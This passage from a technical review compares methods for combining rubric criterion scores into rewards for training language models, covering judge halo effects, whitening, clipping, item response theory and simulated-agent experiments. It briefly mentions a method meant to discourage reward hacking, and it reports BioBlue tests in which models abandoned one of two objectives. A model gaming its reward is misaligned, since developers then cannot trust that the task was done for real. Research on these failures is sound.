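The standard deviations between runs were 0.4 to 0.7 points for the weighted sum, hard gating and GEAR, so these differences are probably not due to chance. GEAR's score also depended on its graph. With Qwen2.5-7B, rewiring the links at random gave 65.6, slightly below the weighted sum, while keeping the right links but using one λ for all of them gave 70.0. Raising each λ to the fourth power, which makes the suppression much stronger, lowered GEAR's score to 68.0. Hard gating did worse than the weighted sum, which Lv and colleagues attribute to a noisy judge, because a mistaken verdict on a parent removes valid credit for its children.

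About half of the improvement came from rewriting the criteria to mention their prerequisites, without changing the weighted sum. A developer could try this first because it needs no new aggregation code.

GEAR also averaged higher than the weighted sum under HealthBench's own protocol, 61.5 to 55.2, with GPT-4.1 as judge. That protocol adds up points, so GEAR's advantage doesn't depend on an evaluation that uses GEAR's graph. In a blind comparison of 250 response pairs, people chose the GEAR response in 72.9% of the cases where they had a preference.

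A separate diagnostic is harder to interpret. Where a child passed and its parent failed, GEAR cut the unearned share of the reward from 0.092 to 0.003. Where both passed, it kept 27% of the child's score, compared with 19% for hard gating. Under the formula, a child whose only parent scores at least 0.5 keeps at least half its score unless the parent has itself lost credit, so 27% is lower than expected. On 300 human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65%.

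### When a judge's scores move together

All of these totals use the judge's scores as given. Teachers and employers who rate people on several qualities often let one overall impression affect every rating, which psychologists call the halo effect. Language-model judges may do the same. This would violate the independence assumption behind the log-sigmoid sum, because one mistaken impression would count once for every criterion.

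Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models score 977 Brazilian exam essays, each rating all five competencies in a single call. The average raw correlation between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across judges. Some correlation is expected, because good writers tend to do well on all five. After a statistical model removed differences in overall essay quality and in the judges' severity, the remaining correlation averaged 0.26 across judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

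People show halo too. On two sets of English essays scored under the same scheme, the median judge had remaining correlations of 0.19 and 0.37. The two trained human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on one set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. Sunkavalli concludes that no credible evidence shows more halo in the judges than in trained people, though the result depends heavily on the statistical model. Among six cheaper judges, scoring each competency in a separate call reduced the median remaining correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. The main method in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also scores one criterion at a time to reduce halo, so a ten-criterion rubric needs ten calls per response.

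Asking the judge for a single overall score doesn't avoid the problem. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), judges compared models' answers overall and on five stated criteria. The models' style scores correlated perfectly with their overall scores, while safety scores hardly differed between most models. The correlation doesn't prove that style caused the verdicts, but there was little sign that safety affected the ranking.

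Correlations also appear between groups of criteria. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses to each HealthBench prompt from an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B. The rewards for five groups of criteria, such as accuracy and communication, had variances of 0.16 to 0.20, while their weighted average had a variance of 0.10. If the groups had equal weights and equal correlations with each other, those figures would imply a correlation of about 0.4. Lan and colleagues argue that the smaller variance of the average weakens the training signal. However, their trainer divides rewards by the standard deviation within each group of responses, which removes the effect of the rewards' overall scale.

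### What correlated scores do to weights

Rubrics can contain the same requirement more than once. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that equal weights then give repeated credit for one property. Partial overlap has a milder form of the same effect. If the scores are standardised, the covariance of the total with criterion k is

wₖ + Σ wⱼ·ρⱼₖ

where ρ is the correlation between two criteria and the sum runs over the other criteria. Suppose three criteria have a weight of 1, two of them have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The covariances are 1.9, 1.9 and 1.0, so the total follows the overlapping pair much more closely than the third criterion.

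Fan and colleagues list correlations between criteria as one source developers use to set weights. *MatrixReward* (2026) calculates each criterion's weight by multiplying the spread of its scores by the sum of 1 − ρ over the other criteria, where ρ is the correlation between each pair. In the example, with equal spreads, the third criterion would get 48% of the weight and the other two 26% each. These weights measure how much distinct information a criterion carries rather than its importance, so the method combines them with prior weights for importance.

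Redundant criteria can also defeat attempts to vary the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits criteria to discourage reward hacking. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being omitted, the method omits all three only 12.5% of the time. It can therefore group similar criteria and drop them together.

A more thorough correction is whitening, which makes the scores uncorrelated before adding them. Correcting for correlation seems to help a little. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whitening in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, using pairs of responses with a known better answer. With GPT-4o as judge, accuracy on the JudgeBench test was 70.0% with equal weights, 72.4% with weights from a language model and 73.3% with whitening. The difference between the last two is about three of the 350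 pairs. On a set of 10,200 human preferences, the figures were 71.2%, 72.6% and 73.7%, and a Llama judge showed the same order on both tests.

In training, whitening can backfire. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that with two criteria weighted a and b, where a is larger, it turns the smaller weight negative whenever the correlation exceeds

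2ab/(a² + b²)

For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, this threshold is 0.55. In the mathematics runs, the format reward counted only for correct answers, so its correlation with accuracy was about 0.98 at step 10. The whitened weights at that correlation are 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format. The policy learned to answer correctly in the wrong format, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

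The tool-calling runs did not collapse, but the benefits were limited to training. With three rewards, the whitened method earned 3.8% more training reward than GDPO, which standardises each reward separately, but its accuracy on new prompts was 43.8%, compared with 44.6% for GDPO. With four rewards, its accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower than GDPO's. The whitened method also standardised rewards over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group, so these differences can't be attributed to whitening alone.

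Whitening can leave some scores unchanged. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) adds a general preference model to a rubric and removes the part of the model's score that the rubric already explains. The original criteria keep their scores.

All these corrections produce sums, so they leave the cross-derivatives at zero. They change how often the reward counts a piece of evidence, and whether they should depends on what the criteria represent. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the criteria as test questions that all measure one underlying quality. Agreement between them is then expected, and a criterion should count for more if it separates good responses from bad ones. On difficult medical and scientific criteria, this method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO. It suits a rubric that lists ten signs of sound medical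 reasoning. Other criteria represent separate benefits, such as a correct diagnosis and a warning about side effects. A patient needs both, so reducing their weights because they often occur together would be a mistake.

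## Tests on fixed answers: which totals rank responses better

Comparing aggregation functions takes little compute if researchers collect several responses to each prompt, have a judge score them once, and combine the same scores in different ways. The responses, criteria and scores stay fixed, so any change in the ranking comes from the aggregation function. Researchers can then count how often each function's ranking agrees with labels or with people's preferences.

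A test like this measures how well a total ranks existing responses. Training changes the responses a model gives, and a total that ranks the fixed set well may give its highest rewards to a kind of response the set doesn't contain.

### Small effects from weights and grouping

*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a flat weighted sum with a hierarchical one that groups related criteria, using expert-written criteria from HealthBench and RubricBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known preferences. It also tests both sums with the weighting scheme of Shen and colleagues. Accuracy on pairs ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with a DeepSeek judge and from 71.3% to 73.3% with a Llama judge. The flat sum was the most accurate with DeepSeek and 0.3 points behind the best with Llama. All four totals are forms of weighted sum, so the comparison doesn't test curves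 or vetoes.

The choice of criteria can matter far more than their weights. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a paper on the search engine Yuanbao, compares a judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 2,000 pairs of search-result sets. Giving every criterion the same weight lowered agreement from 79.3% to 79.0%, while removing the negative criteria lowered it by 6.5 points.

*VisualArtifactSpec 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of slides, graphics, animations and web pages, includes non-linear rules. Its standard score gives less than proportional credit for middling quality ratings, and some checks count only if their whole group passes. Scoring the ratings linearly raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 7.31 points, and crediting each check separately raised Claude Sonnet 5's by 3.14, but the order of the eight systems stayed the same. This is a coarse test because GRPO learns by comparing responses to the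 same prompt, and those can change order even when averages over many tasks don't.

### Reward gain and its imbalance

Fan and colleagues make that finer comparison, using the judge's raw log-probability scores for "yes" against "no". They define the reward gain of a criterion as

gain = average score of responses that meet it − average score of responses that don't

With Mistral-7B as judge, the gains average 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. At equal weights, a criterion with a gain of 31 therefore moves the total more than twice as much as one with a gain of 13, possibly only because the judge is more confident about the first.

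Each score is a baseline for the criterion, plus the gain if the response meets it, plus a residual. When the reward is the average over K criteria, the difference between two responses splits exactly into three parts:

- The base signal is the average gain times the difference in the number of criteria met, divided by K.
- The gain imbalance adds up how far each gain is above or below average, over the criteria that only the first response meets, then subtracts the same sum for the criteria that only the second meets, and divides by K.
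- The residual is the average difference in the leftover errors.

Suppose that one criterion scores −20 when failed and 20 when met, and two others score −5 and 5.

| Response | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets criteria 2 and 3 | −20 | 5 | 5 | −3.3 |
| Meets criterion 1 only | 20 | −5 | −5 | 3.3 |

The gains are 40, 10 and 10, so their average is 20. The first response leads by 20/3, or 6.7, on the base signal. The imbalance term adds −13.3 and there is no residual, so the first response loses by 6.7 even though it meets more criteria.

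Fan and colleagues looked for this pattern in PointRubric, where each prompt has four responses and six criteria. The plain average of Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response, and 86.44% when it favoured the worse one.

The ranking got worse when Fan and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, rescaling every criterion so that failing responses averaged 0 and passing ones averaged 1. They did this with the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The share of prompts with all responses in the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%, and from 84.89% to 79.14% with the stronger judge Qwen3.6-27B.

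Their explanation is that rescaling also magnifies errors. An error of 1 in a score equals a twentieth of a pass when the gain is 20, but half a pass when the gain is 2.

The procedure may also exaggerate the damage. Fan and colleagues estimated the gains separately for each group of responses to a prompt, and they left a criterion on its original scale if every response in the group met it or none did. Scores on that criterion could still differ by several points, while a pass on a rescaled criterion was worth only 1. In their second dataset, RubricHub-6, 444 of the 565 groups had at least one criterion left on its original scale, and the share of correct rankings with Qwen3.6-27B fell from 36.99% to 21.95%. The losses were smaller in every setting when they rescaled sigmoid scores, which stay between 0 and 1 even on criteria that were not rescaled.

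### Clipping at two centres

The sigmoid limits extreme scores, but its midpoint is fixed. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, 94% of the converted scores were above 0.98 or below 0.02, so the reward is close to a count of positive verdicts. If the judge's mistakes leave the better response with fewer positive verdicts, strong scores on other criteria can rarely make up for it. The sigmoid restored the right order in at most 15% of such pairs. It also works badly when a judge's scores are generally negative, since −8 and −4 both become less than 0.02.

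Dual-center clipping, the method that Fan and colleagues propose, sets its limits from the scores in each group:

1. Sort all the scores for a prompt, across responses and criteria.
2. Try every way of splitting the sorted list into a low and a high cluster, and take the median of each.
3. Keep the split with the smallest total distance between the scores and their cluster's median.
4. Raise any score below the lower median to that median, lower any score above the upper median to that one, and average the results.

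In the earlier example, the medians are −5 and 5, so the first response now averages 1.7 and the second −1.7. A sigmoid would also correct that example, because the judge's verdicts in it are all correct.

The table gives the percentage of prompts for which each method put all the responses in the right order. RLVR² converts the scores into wins, ties and losses between responses, then fits a Bradley-Terry utility for each criterion.

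| Method | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 75.30 | 14.87 | 84.89 | 36.99 |
| Pass/fail | 31.41 | 2.30 | 62.83 | 17.17 |
| Sigmoid | 74.58 | 13.45 | 85.13 | 36.11 |
| RLVR² | 65.95 | 13.81 | 84.65 | 38.76 |
| Dual-center clipping | 77.22 | 16.11 | 85.37 | 42.12 |

RubricHub-6 is harder because it has six responses and 16 criteria per prompt. The sigmoid nearly reduces to pass/fail scores, but it ranks responses much better than they do because its tiny remaining differences break ties, and ties count as errors here. Fan and colleagues stretched the sigmoid by factors of up to 32 so that it flattened later, but it still ranked responses less accurately than clipping in all four settings.

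The margins over the next-best method are small, from one prompt out of 417 to 19 out of 565. On a separate PointRubric test set with equal weights and Qwen3.6-27B as judge, raw scores did slightly better (81.57%) than clipping (81.00%). In the table, replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B raised the results for raw scores by about 10 and 22 points, while clipping the scores added at most about 5.

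Most of the benefit comes from limiting high scores. Across both judges and both datasets, clipping on both sides ranked 1,007 of 1,964 groups correctly, and clipping only from above ranked 1,004 correctly. Clipping from above is the cap in the earlier table of saturating curves, so this is some evidence that saturation improves rankings. However, the cap here limits the effect of the judge's confidence, so the result doesn't show that a response can have enough of a quality.

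The test couldn't have shown a benefit from balance, because it defines the correct ranking by the number of criteria met. A total that favours even quality would score worse here even if users preferred its rankings. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built PointRubric with labels from GPT-4o rather than from people. People who audited 100 responses agreed with 90.9% of the labels, weighted by importance, and most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as completeness and clarity.

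A criterion's stated weight may be a poor guide to its influence on the total. In PointRubric, mandatory criteria have a weight of 3 and softer ones a weight of 1. Fan and colleagues used the ranking by weighted score as the target. Putting the same weights into the reward lowered the share of correct rankings in four of ten comparisons and left it unchanged in two, because a criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain. Weights that a small network learned from labelled data raised the share in nine of ten.

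### A large difference in training

Fan and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. They changed only the aggregation and ran each version three times. WritingBench's own scoring model then graded the results:

| Reward | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 43.32 |
| Raw scores | 45.83 |
| Sigmoid | 48.53 |
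| Dual-center clipping | 52.24 |

The standard deviations between runs were at most 0.42, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences are surprisingly large, given how similarly the methods rank fixed responses. The sigmoid ranked responses slightly worse than raw scores did in three of the four settings, yet it gave a better policy. One possible reason is that GRPO uses the spacing of rewards as well as their order, so one extreme score can dominate a group's advantages without changing which response ranks first. Small differences in ranking tests are therefore a poor guide to training. No run used only an upper limit, and the overall scores don't show whether the gains were spread evenly across criteria.

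### Criteria as test questions

In Rubric Response Theory, the method of Yazdani and colleagues, the reward is an estimate of one underlying quality, z, from the whole pattern of pass/fail verdicts. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which controls how sharply the pass rate rises with quality:

probability of passing = Φ(a(z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve. A network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion, and the trainer updates the network with new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the most probable z, given a normal prior centred on zero.

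Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each has a discrimination of 1, and the starting distribution has a standard deviation of 1. A response that meets the two easier criteria scores 0.34, and one that meets the two harder ones scores 0.25, because failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of low quality. A plain count would score them equally. Meeting the criteria one by one, from easiest to hardest, adds 0.73, then 0.68, then 0.73, so this is not a form of diminishing returns.

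With a logistic curve, the part of the log-likelihood that depends on both the verdicts and z is z·Σ(a × verdict), so responses rank exactly as they would under a weighted sum with weights a. When all the discriminations (a) are equal, responses that meet the same number of criteria tie under the logistic curve, but the normal curve separated 83.3% of such pairs of medical responses and 39.3% of such pairs of science responses.

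To test the model on fixed responses, Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict and predicted it from the rest. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen fail. This chance was 79.5% for their method and 69.3% for the average of the other verdicts. But when they compared responses on the same criterion, both methods reached 65.8%, so the improvement came from accounting for which criteria are hard, not from better predicting which response would pass a given one.

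The item-response rewards were more robust than a plain pass rate to some kinds of judging error, but not to others. When artificial errors affected only some of the criteria, the item-response rewards gave advantages 1.3 to 5.1 points more similar to the error-free ones than the pass rate did. The pass rate did better by 0.8 to 1.2 points when the errors affected all criteria equally or made the judge lenient towards long responses.

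For Qwen3.5-4B, training with the method raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points over GRPO with a weighted sum. The difference was −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, and each condition had only one training run. The method may be more useful for reducing the amount of judging, because the model can also select which criteria are worth judging. With half of the criteria judged, Qwen3.5-4B scored within 0.1 points of its result under ordinary GRPO with all of them judged.

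The method assumes that every criterion becomes easier to pass as the one quality rises. Yazdani and colleagues found that this quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. A single quality can describe an accurate but unclear response only as fairly good. The method also doesn't suit criteria that conflict, such as detail and brevity, and the researchers suggest using several qualities for rubrics that contain them.

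### One overall verdict from the judge

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with their weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts and, in a separate run, with implicit aggregation, where the judge gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. The overall rating gave the strongest results across the medical and scientific tests. The researchers describe fixed weighted sums as more controllable but potentially brittle.

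The two versions differ in the information they use as well as in how they combine it, because a rating from 1 to 10 can reward partial success on a criterion and a yes-or-no verdict can't. This result therefore doesn't show that the judge combines criteria in a better, non-linear way. Their test on fixed pairs of medical answers doesn't separate the two explanations either, because it compares overall ratings with and without the rubric.

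An overall rating can have diminishing or increasing returns to a criterion even if nobody designed it that way. Kitch and Shah estimated these returns from reviews of papers at the machine-learning conference ICLR, where each review scores presentation, soundness and contribution from 1 to 4 and adds an overall rating. GPT-4o's overall ratings had diminishing returns to presentation when the other two scores were 2, and increasing returns when they were 3. Human reviewers' ratings were close to linear in both cases. A developer who replaces a formula with a model's overall rating may therefore get diminishing returns for weak responses and increasing returns for good ones.

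### Whether people let strengths offset weaknesses

A direct test of whether strength in one quality makes up for weakness in another would vary two qualities of an answer independently, such as accuracy and clarity, and have people rate all four combinations of high and low. The existing studies are less direct, and the clearest evidence on how people combine qualities into an overall judgement doesn't concern AI responses.

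Kitch and Shah also analysed 75,859 ICLR reviews from 2026. One more point on a criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the paper's other scores were 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. A weighted sum predicted the ratings worse than every more flexible model they tried. Reviewers seem to treat the criteria as complements, so one strength does little to raise the rating of an otherwise weak paper. Part of the effect could come from the rating scale, which leaves little room to distinguish between poor papers.

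Hotel ratings show diminishing returns on individual criteria. When the other aspects had three stars, raising service, location or value from four stars to five had almost no effect on a guest's overall rating, while raising one of them from one star to two had a much larger effect. How people's judgements depart from a weighted sum can therefore vary with the setting.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) contains the nearest thing to an experiment on AI responses. Its original answers were constructed at different quality levels, and the better ones were nearly always longer. When 12 annotators compared the best answers with new, longer versions of weaker ones, the share of judgements favouring the better answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7% (95% interval for the drop: 11 to 41 points). Extra length can apparently offset a large difference in quality, but the annotators may have taken length as a sign of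 thoroughness instead of valuing it for itself.

Studies of votes and ratings mostly estimate a separate effect for each feature. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that more varied citations raised an answer's win rate by 11.7 percentage points and that mismatches between the citations and the reference list lowered it by 10.1. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people and found that length, formatting and refusal language predicted the ratings at least as well as text-based measures of the qualities people had been asked about. These effects show how much of one feature offsets another on average, but not whether that amount changes when one quality is very poor.

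In votes from compar:IA, a French site where users compare models, the link between lists and winning varied with the strength of the model. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) finds that a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of lists went with 13.8% higher odds of winning among the weakest models and 5.4% lower odds among the strongest. Lists may make up for weak content, or strong models may already use as many as readers want. Bold text went with higher odds in both groups, by 20.3% among the weakest models and 13.5% among the strongest.

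People also disagree about how much weight to give each criterion. In one case in *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven raters found the first response warmer and the second more direct, but three preferred the first overall and four preferred the second. An aggregation function fitted to the majority's preference would still rank the two responses in the wrong order for the other three raters.

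## Experiments with simulated agents

In a small simulated world, a researcher can often list every possible outcome, work out the Pareto front and measure exactly how far a trained agent falls short of it. The scores are exact too, so a judge's errors don't distort the comparison. When a language model's answers are accurate but long-winded, by contrast, nobody knows how short they could have been without losing accuracy.

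The most recent of these experiments report hypervolume. This is the size of the region containing every outcome that is at least as good as a fixed reference point on every criterion and no better on any criterion than some outcome the agent achieved. If the reference point is zero, the hypervolume of a single outcome is the product of its scores, so (1.0, 0.2) gets 0.20 and (0.6, 0.6) gets 0.36. Hypervolume therefore favours even outcomes, and totals designed for balance should do well on it.

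### A smooth total that adapts during training

Murillo-González and colleagues trained a wheeled robot in simulation to search for scattered objects, then ran it outdoors. The reward had three criteria: finding objects, avoiding exposure and exploring the whole area. The true Pareto front is unknown for this task, so hypervolume can only rank the methods against each other.

Lowering the smoothness parameter μ shifts effective weight to the worst criterion. If two equally weighted criteria score 0.9 and 0.2, the weaker one gets 51% of the effective weight at μ = 10, 59% at μ = 1, 97% at μ = 0.1 and practically all of it at μ = 0.01. The controller lowers μ steadily during training, but raises it when more than 40% of criterion pairs have conflicting gradients, meaning an update that helps one criterion would hurt the other.

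The full method, PASTA, also changes how the agent learns. It computes a separate gradient for each criterion. Where two gradients conflict, it removes the conflicting part before adding them (gradient projection). The table compares ordinary training with PASTA, with results averaged over eight sets of preference weights and five runs of each. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

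| Total | Ordinary training | PASTA |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.199 | – |
| Smooth Tchebycheff, μ = 10 | 0.200 | 0.262 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff, μ = 5 | 0.192 | 0.290 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff, μ = 1 | 0.187 | 0.281 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff, μ = 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.278 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff, μ = 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.276 |
| Hard Tchebycheff | 0.122 | – |
| Smooth Tchebycheff, adaptive μ | – | 0.291 |

PASTA's hypervolume of 0.291 is 45.5% above the best result from ordinary training. But the middle column is a cleaner test of the total, because only the total changes there. In that column, hypervolume tended to fall as the reward concentrated more on the worst criterion, even though hypervolume favours balance. Murillo-González and colleagues attribute this to starved gradients, meaning that criteria other than the current worst get almost no training signal and the network loses what it had learned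 about them.

Most of PASTA's advantage seems to come from components other than its non-linear total. Without gradient projection, its hypervolume fell to 0.187, slightly below the plain weighted sum. With projection and μ fixed at 10, where the total is close to a weighted sum, it reached 0.262, about two thirds of the way from the weighted sum's result to PASTA's. Adapting μ to conflict added little on average. A fixed μ of 5 gave 0.290, and a version that only lowered μ, ignoring conflict, gave 0.295. The main argument for adapting μ is reliability, because μ = 5 was the worst setting for some preference weights.

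μ may have so little effect in the right-hand column because the published update rule adds the projected gradients without the Tchebycheff weights. Those weights instead affect the training of a second network that predicts future rewards. PASTA also had the highest hypervolume on four simulated walking and running tasks and two drone tasks, but those comparisons change the same components together.

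### Allocating a city's resources

GraphAllocBench, by Jiang and colleagues, comes closer to the ideal of a known trade-off. An agent assigns a city's limited resources to competing demands, adding or removing one unit of production at a time. On the smaller problems, Jiang and colleagues enumerate every possible allocation and divide the agent's hypervolume by the best achievable hypervolume. A single policy takes the preference weights as an input, so they can test it across a grid of weights without retraining.

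They tried several totals, including the hard Tchebycheff total, and found its smooth version the most robust when the front was strongly non-convex. They give no figures for the other totals, so the size of the advantage is unknown. With the smooth total, the agent reached 100% of the best hypervolume on the baseline problem, where each objective is a logarithm of production and the front is smooth. On the two hardest problems it reached only 28% and 30%, though this was still more than any of the three rival methods.

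On one of those problems, 1c, the agent responded correctly to preferences but still reached poor outcomes. Jiang and colleagues measured whether raising an objective's weight raised that objective's value, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The agent scored 0.955 but reached only 28% of the best hypervolume.

Compromise can also waste resources. Some objectives give no reward until production passes a threshold, such as five units, which is a practical example of increasing returns. An agent that divides its resources among objectives may stay below the threshold and get nothing for the resources it used there. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is why many of the agent's solutions to such problems are worse than others it found.

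### Soft maximin

An earlier set of experiments tested curves that penalise losses more than they reward gains. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, add up transformed scores. Their most successful curve, SFELLA, is

f(x) = ln(x + 1) for x above 0, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

The function's slope is 0.25 at x = 3, 1 at zero and about 20 at x = −3. A small change in x at −3 therefore counts about 80 times as much as the same change at 3.

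Smith and colleagues used four grid worlds to test whether agents would finish a task without causing damage. In two of them, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one. A dropped bottle breaks in one version and can be picked up again in the other. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way without trapping the box in a corner. In Doors, the quick route passes through doors that the agent should close behind it. The agent received a task score and a small penalty for side effects, but the researchers graded it on a hidden score with much larger penalties, such as 50 points for each broken bottle.

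They compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with a threshold rule, under which the task score counts only once the side-effect score reaches a set level. They also repeated the runs with each score multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100. For a plain sum, this is the same as changing a weight. The table gives the average hidden scores after training.

| World | Plain sum | Plain sum, side effects × 100 | Threshold rule | SFELLA |
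|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −4.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 4.4 |

SFELLA clearly beat the unadjusted sum in two worlds, made no difference with unbreakable bottles and mostly failed in Sokoban. But a plain sum with a heavier penalty for side effects scored within a tenth of a point of the best method in every world. The unadjusted sum's failures therefore come from its weights rather than from being linear. In Doors, closing the doors takes two extra moves and loses two points, while leaving them open loses only one, so the unadjusted sum is higher with the doors open.

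The curve's practical advantage is that its results depend less on choosing the right scale for the task score. In Doors and with breakable bottles, SFELLA kept its full score when Smith and colleagues multiplied the task score by anything from 0.01 to 100, while the plain sum did badly at factors of 10 and 100. But with unbreakable bottles, multiplying the task score by 100 lowered SFELLA's result to 33.2 and left the plain sum's at 43.7.

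SFELLA also made fewer serious mistakes during learning in some worlds. In the world with breakable bottles, its hidden score averaged 6.5 over the whole of training, compared with 1.8 for the threshold rule. An agent following the threshold rule sometimes stopped making progress there, because any move that could finish the task also risked dropping a bottle. In Sokoban, the threshold rule scored higher, averaging 10.8 compared with −10.3 for SFELLA.

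### What an even split costs

Another of Smith and colleagues' worlds is simple enough to calculate how much of the sum an agent gives up by balancing food and drink. The agent moves between a food tile and a drink tile, with a gap between them. Each step on the food tile adds 0.1 food and removes 0.09 drink. Each step on the drink tile adds 0.02 drink and removes 0.018 food. Staying on the food tile gives the highest sum, a net 0.010 per step, but the agent's supply of drink keeps falling.

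Two totals from research on fairness suit this problem. Nash welfare multiplies the scores together. A generalised Gini total sorts the scores and gives the largest weight to the lowest one. If we ignore the small loss from crossing the gap, an agent that spends a sixth of its time on food gains 0.0017 of each resource per step. Any generalised Gini total that gives the lower score at least 1.08 times the weight of the higher one is highest at this split, and Nash welfare is highest at almost the same one. The combined gain is 0.0033 per step, so keeping the gains equal reduces the total return by two thirds. These figures are calculated for the best possible behaviour, and a learning agent may do worse.

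Smith and colleagues compared agents trained with SFELLA and with MORE, an earlier exponential curve that flattens completely for large gains. Over the last 5,000 steps, the SFELLA agents gained about 0.0014 drink and 0.0002 food per step, and the MORE agents gained about 0.0014 and 0.0001. Both avoided the steady loss that comes from collecting only food, but their combined gains were less than half of what the even split offers. They spent about a third of their time in the gap.

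Adding a third resource, gold, showed a disadvantage of a curve that flattens completely. When each visit to the gold tile yielded 1.6 gold, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps there and the MORE agent 40. The SFELLA agent gave up a little food and drink for a large gain in gold. The MORE agent's visits to the gold tile peaked at a yield of 0.2 to 0.4 and fell at higher yields, because extra gold was worth almost nothing to it once it had some.

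### Language models that ignore diminishing returns

In all of these experiments, the total guided the agent's learning or its choice of action. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested something different: whether language models that have finished training respect diminishing returns when a task has them. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, four kinds of task in plain text:

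- harvesting a resource that regrows, without exhausting it;
- keeping one quantity near a target despite random disturbances;
- keeping two quantities near their targets;
- harvesting two resources with diminishing returns, under a limit on the total harvested per step.

Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. After every step, it saw the current state and its rewards, which followed the stated curve.

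Both models mostly succeeded when they had a single target. With two resources, they often began sensibly and then harvested only one. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started by harvesting 3 units of the first resource and 7 of the second. By step 11 it was harvesting 10 and 0, and it kept doing so until the end, with final totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint about the need for balance improved performance notably but didn't prevent every failure. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini started with an even split but had abandoned the first resource by step 6.

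The most extreme example comes from the task with two targets, where GPT-4o mini began raising its consumption of one quantity by five units at nearly every step and ended almost 11,000 units above the target. In the published extract from that run, the other quantity stayed within ten units of its target, so the model hadn't neglected it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose write that the models did neglect the other objective in this task, but in a blog post on the same experiments, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, they and Datta Gupta write that this happened only sometimes.

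Neither account gives failure rates, so words such as "frequently" are hard to interpret. In the blog post's comments, Pihlakas argues that averaging over runs would hide the problem, since a run that favours one resource cancels out a run that favours the other. That is a good reason not to average the harvests, but the team could still have counted the runs that ended with one resource abandoned. Pihlakas and colleagues plan a follow-up test with complementary goods, like left and right shoes, where extra units of one are nearly worthless without the other.

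They suggest that developers may have caused the failures by training the models on linear totals. The experiment can't test this, because it doesn't compare models trained with different totals. They also suggest that a model increasingly copies its own recent actions. This explanation fits the long runs of identical choices at least as well. A reward with diminishing returns makes balance the best strategy, but a model has to work that out from the feedback and keep acting on it. Training on such a reward might help, though a model could learn to write balanced answers without learning to divide a harvest sensibly.

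### Applying the results to language-model training

The arithmetic of the totals carries over to language models, because it doesn't depend on what kind of agent produces the scores. The problem of starved gradients probably carries over too. Smith and colleagues' rescaled runs suggest a useful control for language-model experiments, which is to compare a non-linear total with a tuned weighted sum as well as an equally weighted one.

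PASTA's remedy would be harder to transfer. It needs a separate gradient for each criterion, which takes little compute for three criteria and a small network but a lot for a rubric of 20 criteria and a large language model. It also rescales each score by the range seen so far in training, which doesn't suit rubrics that change with every prompt.

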